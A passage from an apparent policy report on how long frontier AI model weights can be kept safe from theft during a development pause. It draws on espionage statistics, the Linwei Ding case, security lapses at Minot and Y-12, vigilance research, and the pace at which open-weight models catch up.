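The evidence on circumstances is somewhat better. Among offenders who began in 1990 or later, 51% were at least 40 years old when they started, and only 16% were in their twenties. Age is a rough guide to how long someone had held a clearance, but it suggests that many had worked for years before they offended. Jim Nicholson joined the CIA in the 1980s and began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He blamed a bitter and costly divorce. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a military contractor, was 59 when he met a Chinese graduate student and began taking classified documents home to help answer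 her questions.

The pattern was different in the 1980s, when 56% of offenders were under 30. Many of them were young servicemen who wanted money, and they often failed. Some people also become spies before they have any access, such as agents a state plants in an organization. Neither character nor circumstances explains every case, so a developer should expect some risk from both new arrivals and people it has trusted for years.

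Employers were slow to notice spies. Of the 48 recent offenders who passed on information, 34 kept spying for at least a year, and catching a spy after a year is probably too late to protect model weights. Herbig welcomed a fall in the share of offenders who spied for five years or more, from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. Part of that fall may not be real, because the longest recent cases, like the longest recent intrusions, may not have ended or been discovered yet.

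### Why one refusal does not end the risk

Since 1990, 59% of offenders have volunteered without being approached. Of the 27 recruits, foreign intelligence services brought in 16 and friends or relatives brought in 11. Money was the most common motive, at 28%, followed by divided loyalties at 22%. Grievance and the wish to please somebody were nearly tied for third.

These motives can appear long after a company has vetted someone. An employee who turns down a recruiter's offer in the first year of a pause may, by the second, be in debt, have lost a promotion, or have started a relationship with someone who asks for favours. The recruiter can also try again or send a friend.

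Suppose that 2% of employees would agree to help a recruiter at any given time, and that each person's vulnerability usually lasts about a year. A recruiter who could approach all 1,000 people at the start of a pause would find about 20 willing to help. Repeating this at the start of the second and third years would bring the total to about 60, because most of the vulnerable people would be different each time. In a group of 30, the recruiter would find an average of fewer than one person on the first attempt and about two over three years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a long pause gives a patient recruiter more chances even if the staff never changes.

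Repeated approaches also carry a risk for the recruiter, because anyone who refuses may report the offer and warn the developer. Recruiters can reduce this risk by building a relationship before they ask for anything, which takes time. When the FBI tested Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, an undercover agent courted him for five months. The FBI then sent a letter that appeared to come from Russia, and Hoffman agreed to help within hours. He later said he needed money and liked the thrill.

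### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, also involved long service and a new job offer. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres that train and run Google's AI models. He began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the US Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of his indictment. About three weeks later, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer.

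The indictment alleged that Ding continued uploading until May 2023 and disguised the files so that Google's data-loss monitoring missed them. He spent five months of that period in China, where he attended meetings to raise money for the company, and later founded his own. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described trial evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

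In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

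Ding had worked at Google for three years before the first known upload, so even perfect vetting in 2019 might have found nothing. The thefts lasted nearly a year even though the judge, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, called them "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more careful insider might have continued for longer.

The case is much weaker evidence about weights, because Ding took documents about chips, networking and software. A cap on outbound data low enough to stop a thief from copying the weights would still let 2,000 pages through.

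### What former staff can still do

Employees who leave can no longer copy the weights if the developer cancels their access promptly and they have not kept a copy. The period just before they leave is therefore dangerous. Two of the offenders Herbig describes, Jeffrey Charlton and Brian Orr, set classified material aside when they saw they would lose access, and later tried to sell it. Ding made his final download shortly before he resigned. A developer that plans to remove people from the list should cancel their access before it tells them.

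Former staff can also give away what they remember. Of the 62 offenders who had no current clearance when they began, ten relied on their own memory of secrets and one relied on somebody else's. Hoffman wrote out submarine secrets from memory after he retired. Nicholson sold more information from prison about ten years after his arrest, using his son as a courier. The Russians wanted to know how the Americans had caught him, and he named the CIA examiner whose lie-detector test he had failed.

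A former employee of an AI company could describe where it keeps the weights, who can reach them, and how the guards and monitoring work. The developer can make some of this information obsolete by moving the servers and changing its routines, but it can't do the same for the algorithms that former staff remember.

How long a former employee's knowledge stays useful depends on how fast the field advances. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the knowledge goes out of date quickly. It would stay useful for longer in a coordinated pause that also slowed research.

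The developer with 1,000 posts and 20% turnover has 600 former staff after three years. They add about 900 person-years of knowledge to the 3,000 from its current staff. People who left before the pause began also add to this total.

### A model of how long secrets last

In 2016 the physicist David Grimes published a model of how long a group of people can keep a secret. It suits the risk from knowledge better than the risk of copying, because everyone who knows the secret can reveal it for as long as they live. If p is the chance that one person reveals it in a year and N is the number who know, the group's leak rate is

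φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When pN is small, this is almost the same as multiplying p by N, so the model closely resembles the person-year formula. Grimes estimated p from exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance.

The first version of Grimes's calculation contained a mathematical error. It found the chance that a secret had already leaked by multiplying the current leak rate by the total time elapsed, which works only if the rate is constant. Grimes's published *Correction* (2016) replaced this product with the area under the leak-rate curve, which also determines the cumulative probability of theft.

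The error would mislead any developer that cut its access list, because removing people lowers the risk only from then on. Suppose that 1,000 people have access for the first six months of a three-year pause, and 30 have it after that. At a q of 1 in 10,000, the chance of theft is 4.9% by the time of the cut. The original method would put the three-year risk at 0.9%, because it would count only 30 people for the whole pause. The correct figure is 5.6%.

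*The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017), by the science writer Martin Robbins, attacked Grimes's mathematics. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that the original analysis had been conservative, so its conclusions should hold, but that someone should check. Robbins answered that if correcting a major error leaves the conclusion unchanged, readers should question the method. Grimes maintained that the main results stood because he had calculated them for groups of constant size.

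That answers the mathematical objection but not the doubt about the data. The data include only secrets that came out, not those people have kept, so p may be too high for secrets in general. Many leakers also want to expose wrongdoing, which is not a reason to sell weights in secret. Grimes's lowest value of p was about 4 in a million. The table lists it with the other two rates, and none of the three comes from thefts of weights.

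| Chance per person-year | Basis | 30 people for three years | 1,000 people for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | Known American spies, with an assumed three million clearances | Under 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 250,000 | Grimes's lowest leak rate | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | 0.9% | 26% |

If either of the lower rates were right, insiders would be a minor part of the risk even in a long pause where 1,000 people had access. A developer that believes its staff are more exposed than those rates imply has much more reason to give fewer people access.

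### Cutting the list to a few dozen people

Security specialists disagree about how far a developer can restrict access. RAND's analysis supports a short list of people with access to the weights, because staff who only run the model can use a restricted interface. On that view, a company could reduce the number of people able to copy the weights to the low tens while most of its researchers kept working.

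Thiergart doubted that AI companies could adopt the strict separation of information typical of secret US government programmes. She thought companies that have to keep innovating at a competitive pace could not accept the loss of productivity. She also thought that government security clearances take too long, and that many key technical staff are not US citizens and would be impossible to replace.

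The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because her objection is mostly about who may know things, while the figure in the low tens counts only the people who can copy one file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also distinguished protecting algorithms from guarding weights. They regarded separating information as the central way to protect algorithms, but expected it to restrict daily work more than guarding weights does. A company could plausibly have 30 people who can copy the weights and 1,000 who know how they were made.

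A pause should make it easier to limit the number of people with access to the weights. A developer that has stopped training and is withholding the model needs nobody to serve it to customers and fewer engineers to work on the weights. If rivals have paused too, the need to keep pace with them is also a much weaker reason for broad access. In a unilateral pause that reason still applies, because the company's other projects have to keep up.

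The main obstacle to keeping the access list short is the safety research that the pause is supposed to allow. Some of this research requires changing a model or examining its internal workings, which may be difficult through a restricted interface. If the developer paused to study the model, more researchers will ask for access as the months pass. Each exception adds person-years of access until someone revokes it, and a list of 30 people could grow to 200 without anyone deciding that it should. Some people may resent being removed, and low morale can weaken security in other ways.

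Shortening the access list may also reduce the risk less than the formula implies. An intelligence service that could approach 30 employees a year would approach each person on a list of 1,000 about once in 33 years, but each person on a list of 30 every year. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 24% of Herbig's offenders since 1990. If such approaches account for the same share of the insider risk, and their number and success rate stay the same when the list shrinks, cutting the list from 1,000 people to 30 would lower the three-year risk from 26% to about 8%, rather than to the 0.9% the formula gives.

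The two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard helps, because the service must then recruit two of the 30. But one recruit can bring in another. Marta Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1983, met Ana Montes at graduate school the following year and recruited her. Montes became the US Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for 17 years.

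## How security discipline and funding change over a long pause

Limiting access to a few people protects the weights only while the developer enforces the limit. Over several years, the people who wrote the rules may leave, their successors may find shortcuts, and the company may run short of money. Erosion is a rise in the hazard rate caused by weakening defenses. It can happen even if attackers try no more often and have no better tools, because each attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

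Security can weaken in several ways during a long pause. Guards who never see a real alarm may stop looking closely. An exception made for one urgent job may become routine. When experienced staff leave, the people who remain may not know why a rule exists. Equipment breaks, software goes unpatched, and a copy of the weights may sit forgotten on an old server. A shrinking budget makes most of these problems worse, because the company puts off repairs and doesn't replace people who leave.

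In an invented example, the monthly theft risk is 0.5% just after a full check and repair of the defences, and rises by 0.05 percentage points each month until the next one.

| Length of pause | No erosion | Erosion, with a full repair every six months | Erosion, with no repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| 36 months | 16.5% | 20% | 39% |

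Erosion hardly matters in a three-month pause, but in a three-year pause without repairs, the monthly risk climbs to 2.25% and the cumulative risk is more than twice what it would be without erosion. Repairs every six months remove most of the difference, provided each check finds everything that has gone wrong.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators were missing German submarines, and in 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone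 call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging them to pay attention had no effect.

Mackworth measured a decline within one shift, so his results don't show that guards get worse from one year to the next. Because a break could reverse the decline, a developer can limit it by keeping shifts at the screen short.

Research on rare targets is more relevant to a long pause. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among up to 18 objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

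| Experiment | Targets missed when half the images had one | Targets missed when 1% or 2% had one |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare target but had answered too quickly. When people could correct their answers, the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant. But haste may not be the whole explanation, because Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they could answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no effect of rarity in a fairly easy search for signs of disease, even among novices.

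Real attempts to steal weights would probably make up far less than 1% of the alerts a security team checks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the team's miss rate rose from 7% to 30% during a pause, about four times as many attacks would get past it, although automatic controls might still stop some of them.

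None of these experiments lasted for months. They are good evidence that people are bad at watching for rare events, but they don't show that people get steadily worse at it. A security team would get worse during a pause if real incidents became rarer, or if its members came to believe that incidents had become rarer.

Planted tests may help by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls. Adding 50 test images that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real, rare Ts. But when people had to search for two letters, the benefit depended on how often the tests contained each one. A developer that always simulates the same kind of theft may therefore train its staff to notice only that kind. Tests may also be no better than adding a second checker. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases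 did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

### The missing checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, although everyone involved believed they were unarmed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened. The squadron had changed its plan for which missiles to move, but its daily work documents still listed the old ones. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and three other groups then failed to make the checks their own procedures required. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts that the armed missiles sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

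The four failures were related because the groups shared a wrong belief about the missiles and many crews had picked up the same habits. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started connecting the trailer during the check to save time. Earlier crews had marked unarmed missiles with several placards and orange cones, but Minot used a single sheet of paper. Bomber units had also stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover.

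Inspectors noticed none of this. Some of their inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the review, later told the Senate that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

The board blamed a decline that had lasted more than a decade. In 1990 generals and senior civilians worked full time on nuclear weapons, but by 2007 colonels and mid-level officials did that work. Bomber crews estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. In 1995 an advisory committee had warned that the units' remaining nuclear experience would soon disappear unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it.

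Land-based missile units, which did only nuclear work, had stayed focused and still signed for warheads at each handover. This suggests that divided attention did more damage than the passage of time. A company that withholds one model while selling others resembles the bomber units, because most of its staff will spend most of their time on other work.

The Air Force removed several commanders and tightened its instructions. The board recommended bringing back signed handovers, storing armed and unarmed missiles separately, and inspecting every task. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that three and a half years after the incident, the board found progress but still some serious problems, and by then was recommending fewer inspections.

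### A broken camera at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that a camera covering that area had been broken for about six months. Another security feature, which would probably have detected the trespassers immediately, was also broken, and nobody knew for how long. Routine tests had checked only that the device was sending a picture.

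When equipment failed, Y-12 often sent a guard to look instead. One official told the investigators that cost could make such stopgaps permanent. Another thought that relying too much on these stopgaps, together with frequent false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. On the night of the break-in, an officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. A movable camera showed the trespassers, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers.

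The officials overseeing the site thought it was one of the best in the country. They relied on quarterly reports that drew on the contractor's assessments of its own work. They also received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody had worked out how much the faults together weakened security. A developer that grades its own security during a pause could make the same mistake, even if every item in its reports is accurate.

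After the break-in, Y-12 repaired most of its critical equipment, took steps to reduce false alarms and began building more barriers. The government also put the guards and the security equipment under the same contractor. But one repaired camera failed again within days, and an inspector found that a test for the guards had probably leaked the day before it was due. Even after more than $50 million of upgrades, experts thought the security systems needed extensive re-engineering, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article from the watchdog group POGO. Repairs may therefore restore less of a developer's security than is assumed in the six-month column of the first table.

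### Smallpox in a cardboard box

On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a cold room near Washington before his laboratory moved. He and a colleague found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him, containing 327 old vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended keeping the virus only at two other sites, one in the United States and one in Russia.

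The FDA (2016) concluded from the labels that the vials dated from about 1946 to 1964. It had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003, when the government introduced a programme to control dangerous germs. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no single person was responsible for everything in it. In response, the FDA searched all its storage areas, put one named person in charge of each, and required departing scientists to hand over or destroy dangerous samples. It also planned unannounced audits.

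Investigators never established who had owned the smallpox vials. Bernard noted in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus* that storage once considered standard practice can become a serious danger when circumstances change. The same could happen with model weights. A researcher may make an extra copy for a routine test, months before the company decides that the model is too dangerous to release. If the company then moves only the main copy to a guarded server, a thief may find the test copy.

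A file of several terabytes is easier to find than a glass vial, because it takes up expensive storage and software can search for it. Compressed copies and copies held by outside suppliers are harder to trace. The developer should therefore list every copy at the start of the pause, while the people who made the copies still work there.

The three cases give only a rough idea of how fast erosion happens. Six months was long enough for a broken camera to matter at Y-12, while the decline behind the Minot incident took more than a decade. Nobody stole anything in these cases, and all three are well known because something went wrong. Other institutions may have guarded dangerous materials just as long without a serious lapse, so the cases can't show how likely erosion is.

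### Security work that a pause makes easier

A pause may also make the weights safer. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported in December that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third security level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said that they had not fully reached even that level. To improve, she said, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models.

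A developer that has stopped developing more capable models has much less reason to avoid those measures. It can move the withheld model to a few isolated machines, which would be impossible for a model that customers use over the internet. Engineers who used to run training can help close old accounts, remove unnecessary software and replace equipment. At Y-12, workers who should have been repairing equipment were busy installing an $85 million upgrade, so the repairs fell behind. A paused developer may have enough people for both repairs and upgrades.

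Isolation could also make the security team's job easier. Suppose a commercial service produces 10,000 alerts a month, an isolated server produces 20, and one alert in each set is a real attack. The real attack is then 0.01% of the commercial service's alerts and 5% of the isolated server's. With only 20 alerts, the team also has time to investigate each one thoroughly.

These benefits are greatest in a coordinated pause. A developer that pauses alone may move its engineers to other products to keep up with rivals. Engineers who are good at training models may also know little about security, and some may leave if there are no new models to build. Developers can hire security specialists, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. But developers have to keep paying those specialists for as long as they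 hold the weights.

### Paying for security without income from the model

A withheld model earns nothing from customers, but guarding it costs money every month. The Y-12 uranium plant planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. At that rate, guarding a model would cost $450 million over three years and $750 million over five. This comparison is rough, because a few rooms of servers should need fewer guards than a uranium plant but also need expensive protection against hackers.

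A company that still sells older models can pay for security out of its income, and during a pause it also saves the cost of training new ones. If it pauses alone, customers may gradually move to rivals with better models, leaving less money for security in the third year than in the first. In a coordinated pause, it should keep its customers longer. In either case, managers may be tempted to cut security spending on a model that brings in no money, especially if they know of no attempts to steal it.

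Y-12 made security cuts despite having government funding. The government dropped a planned extra barrier around the uranium building during construction, and some officials said this was to save money. In December 2011 the government told the site to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard contractor then ended nightly patrols inside the site and planned to cut 70 jobs, but cancelled the job cuts after the break-in. Government officials said that better technology and changes to the site had made the budget reductions possible, but the broken camera was part of the technology meant to protect the site. The investigators did not establish whether the trespassers would have failed without the cuts.

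A company whose business has stopped altogether is in a much worse position, because it has to pay for security out of its savings. Suppose, again for illustration, that the monthly theft risk is 0.5% for two years, and that the money then runs out and the risk rises to 3% for the third year. The three-year risk is then 38%, compared with 16.5% if the company could keep paying. The company could reduce the danger by setting aside enough money for the whole pause at the start, but it is hard to know how much is enough if the pause is open-ended.

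Governments could also pay for security, or require companies to. Mehta reported that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do "a lot more" about security and should be required to. Rosen wanted the government to give them specialist help and classified information about threats. A legal requirement may be enough for a company with a healthy income, but if a company runs out of money and cannot comply, the government would have to pay for its security or take over the weights itself.

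OpenAI and Anthropic had these security gaps while they were selling their models, so a lack of income cannot fully explain them. If Rosen is right that better security would slow development, a pause removes one obstacle to better security, though falling income may create another. Which effect matters more probably depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI's halt in the autumn of 2026 lasted less than five weeks, too short to show whether a company would maintain its security budget over several years.

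As a last resort, a developer that can no longer afford to guard the weights can destroy them, if it knows where every copy is. In a coordinated pause, other participants may want to witness the destruction, as WHO officials did in February 2015 when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention destroyed smallpox vials that had been found in a cold room.

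## How fast a withheld model loses its value to a thief

Whether a developer should pay to guard a model for years depends on how much harm its theft could still do in the later years. By the thirtieth month of a pause, better models may be free to download, in which case stealing the weights would do little harm. The cumulative probability of theft doesn't account for this, because it counts a theft in the thirtieth month the same as one on the first day.

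The expected loss weights each possible theft by its harm. Let V(t) be the extra harm that a theft at time t would cause, compared with no theft. Let f(t) be the density of theft times, which is the hazard rate at time t multiplied by the chance that the weights are still safe then. Over a hold of length T,

expected loss = ∫₀ᵀ f(t)V(t) dt

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate h is constant at 2% a month and that the harm halves every six months. The harm is then V₀e^(−kt), where V₀ is the harm from a theft on the first day and k is (ln 2)/6, or about 0.116 per month. The integral becomes

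expected loss = V₀ × h/(h + k) × (1 − e^(−(h + k)T))

The last bracket is always less than 1, so the expected loss never exceeds 0.02/0.136, or about 15% of V₀, however long the hold lasts. If the harm does not fall, k is zero and the expected loss is V₀ multiplied by the cumulative probability of theft, or 51% of V₀ after three years.

| Length of hold | Harm halves every 6 months | Harm halves every 2 years | Harm stays the same |
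|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 12 months | 12% | 18% | 21% |
| 36 months | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| 60 months | 15% | 39% | 70% |

The chance of theft is the same in all three columns. Over a three-month hold, how fast the model loses value makes little difference to the expected loss. Extending the hold from one year to three adds about three percentage points to the expected loss if the harm from a theft halves every six months, but 30 points if the harm stays the same.

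### Rivals who keep working and rivals who stop

In a unilateral pause, other companies keep training better models, so the withheld model soon falls behind. The column with the fastest decline is probably the best guide for this case. In a coordinated pause, nobody is supposed to train anything better, so the withheld model remains one of the best in the world, and stealing it in the third year could do as much harm as stealing it in the first week.

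A company that never paused would also face this risk, because it would keep replacing its best model with a better one and so always have something valuable to steal. A unilateral pause reduces the harm a thief can do, compared with carrying on, because the developer stops adding new models that could be stolen. This advantage is smaller in a coordinated pause.

Research can reduce the value of stolen weights even when nobody trains a frontier model. If a thief values the weights at what it would cost to train an equal model, and better algorithms keep halving that cost about every eight months, weights worth $300 million at the start of a pause are worth about $13 million three years later. At a 2% monthly hazard rate, the expected loss would then level off at 19% of V₀. A coordinated pause that stopped research as well as training would prevent most of this decline.

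Even a constant V may understate the danger of a long coordinated pause, because an early thief has more time to use the model while everyone else is paused. Suppose the harm is proportional to that time, so that V(t) is T − t months of use. The expected loss is then T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h. If h is 2% a month, the expected loss is 1.3 months of use in a one-year pause and 10.3 months in a three-year pause. Tripling the pause raises the expected loss nearly eightfold because a theft becomes both more likely and more useful to the thief.

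### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give the best evidence of how fast a closed model loses its lead. Few people have a reason to steal a withheld model once a free one is as good.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score of 337 matched what Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

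The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag built up afterward, with no successor released. Among the earlier models Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer, at an estimated six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity-only version of the capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. In October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advised caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

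The two estimates differ partly because they measure different skills and partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, much closer to Raschka's figure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months this July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

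Public tests may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public test data and by eight to ten months on those with private test data. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions.

These figures give the time until a closed model has no lead left over free ones, so they are not half-lives. If the harm from a theft stayed at V₀ for six months and then dropped to zero, the expected loss at a 2% hazard rate would stop growing at 11% of V₀, or at 6% if the drop came after three months. So for a model no better than the best ones on sale, a six-month half-life is, if anything, too long.

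### Why the public gap says little about a withheld model

A withheld model may be much better than anything on sale. Raschka compared open models only with closed ones that the public could use, and pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a developer's withheld model is six months ahead of the best model on sale. If open models trail the models on sale by three to seven months, a thief who steals the withheld model on the first day has one that is nine to 13 months ahead of any that can be downloaded. Outsiders can't measure the developer's lead because they have no access to the model.

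Anthropic's Mythos is a useful test because the company restricted it to about 40 firms in April 2026, but outsiders still had some results for it. The preview version scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and GLM-5.3 had not matched that score six months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that Moonshot's open model did about as well as Mythos 5, the June version, on three simulated networks built for hacking tests. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the April preview, anyone could download a rough match for the preview about seven months after its announcement.

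That is strong evidence that a unilateral hold loses much of its value within a year, at least for one model and one skill. The tests had limits, since neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network. Moonshot and Z.ai were also working at full speed throughout, and the gap would stop closing in a coordinated pause that included them.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Open models may have caught up so fast partly because their makers trained them on the answers of closed models, a practice called distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024, that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and that it had significantly shortened their development times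 and cut their training costs.

The list includes Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.AI, which makes GLM. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier version of its current model, and Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The companies allegedly hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations", which got them past regional restrictions and made the requests hard to trace.

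AI companies had reported similar campaigns earlier in the year. Lawfare noted that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. China rejects the agencies' account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The article also noted that the agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them.

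If the agencies are right, a company can get much of what it wants from a model on the market by distilling it into an imperfect copy, without breaking into anyone's servers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that foreign actors could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But an imperfect copy is good enough for many purposes, and distillation is much cheaper and less risky than an intelligence operation.

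Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so a hold removes this substitute for theft. A company or state that wants a withheld model's abilities has to steal the weights or wait for someone else to build an equally capable model. Some of those who now distil models could therefore turn to theft, although a company willing to break a rival's terms of use may not be willing to steal its weights.

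The lag figures are also less reliable for a withheld model. Open developers have taken three to seven months to catch up when they could learn from the closed models ahead of them. In a unilateral pause they still can, because rivals soon sell models about as good as the withheld one. In a coordinated pause, the best models on sale don't improve. Developers could get close to those models by distilling them but would probably struggle to go much further, so the withheld model would keep its lead for longer than the figures imply.

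### Whether anyone would want the weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much in many cases. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the model had not been on sale before, the owner could release its best model and undercut the thief. The thief would also learn little about how to build better models, since the weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee questions why it would if free models are only a couple of months behind.

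That argument is fairly strong for a model already on sale, and it gets stronger during a unilateral pause as rivals catch up. It is much weaker for a thief who wants the model for hacking, surveillance or weapons development, because such a thief doesn't need to make a profit. Banerjee lists removing a model's safeguards among the reasons to steal one. The argument also depends on free models staying close behind, which a coordinated pause might prevent.

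Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The example is a future OpenAI model that makes the company's research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way, which would make it much easier for a country that was behind to overtake the leaders. If that country was 18 months behind and the speed-up applied fully, it would close the gap in less than four months during a coordinated pause, because the leaders would not be advancing. It would then move ahead of them.

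The thief would probably not get the full speed-up, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A thief with a seventh as many chips as the United States could think of new experiments faster than it could run them. Still, the stolen model might help it find methods that need fewer chips, and whatever it learned in the first months would remain useful after the model was out of date.

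A model that greatly speeds up AI research is also one of the most likely reasons governments would agree to a pause. Banerjee's doubts therefore apply least to the models that a coordinated pause would most need to protect.

### Danger that outlasts the lead

A thief's lead over everyone else ends when others have an equally good model, but the stolen model can still do everything it could before. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is as dangerous in its third year as in its first, unless the hospital has improved its defences by then.

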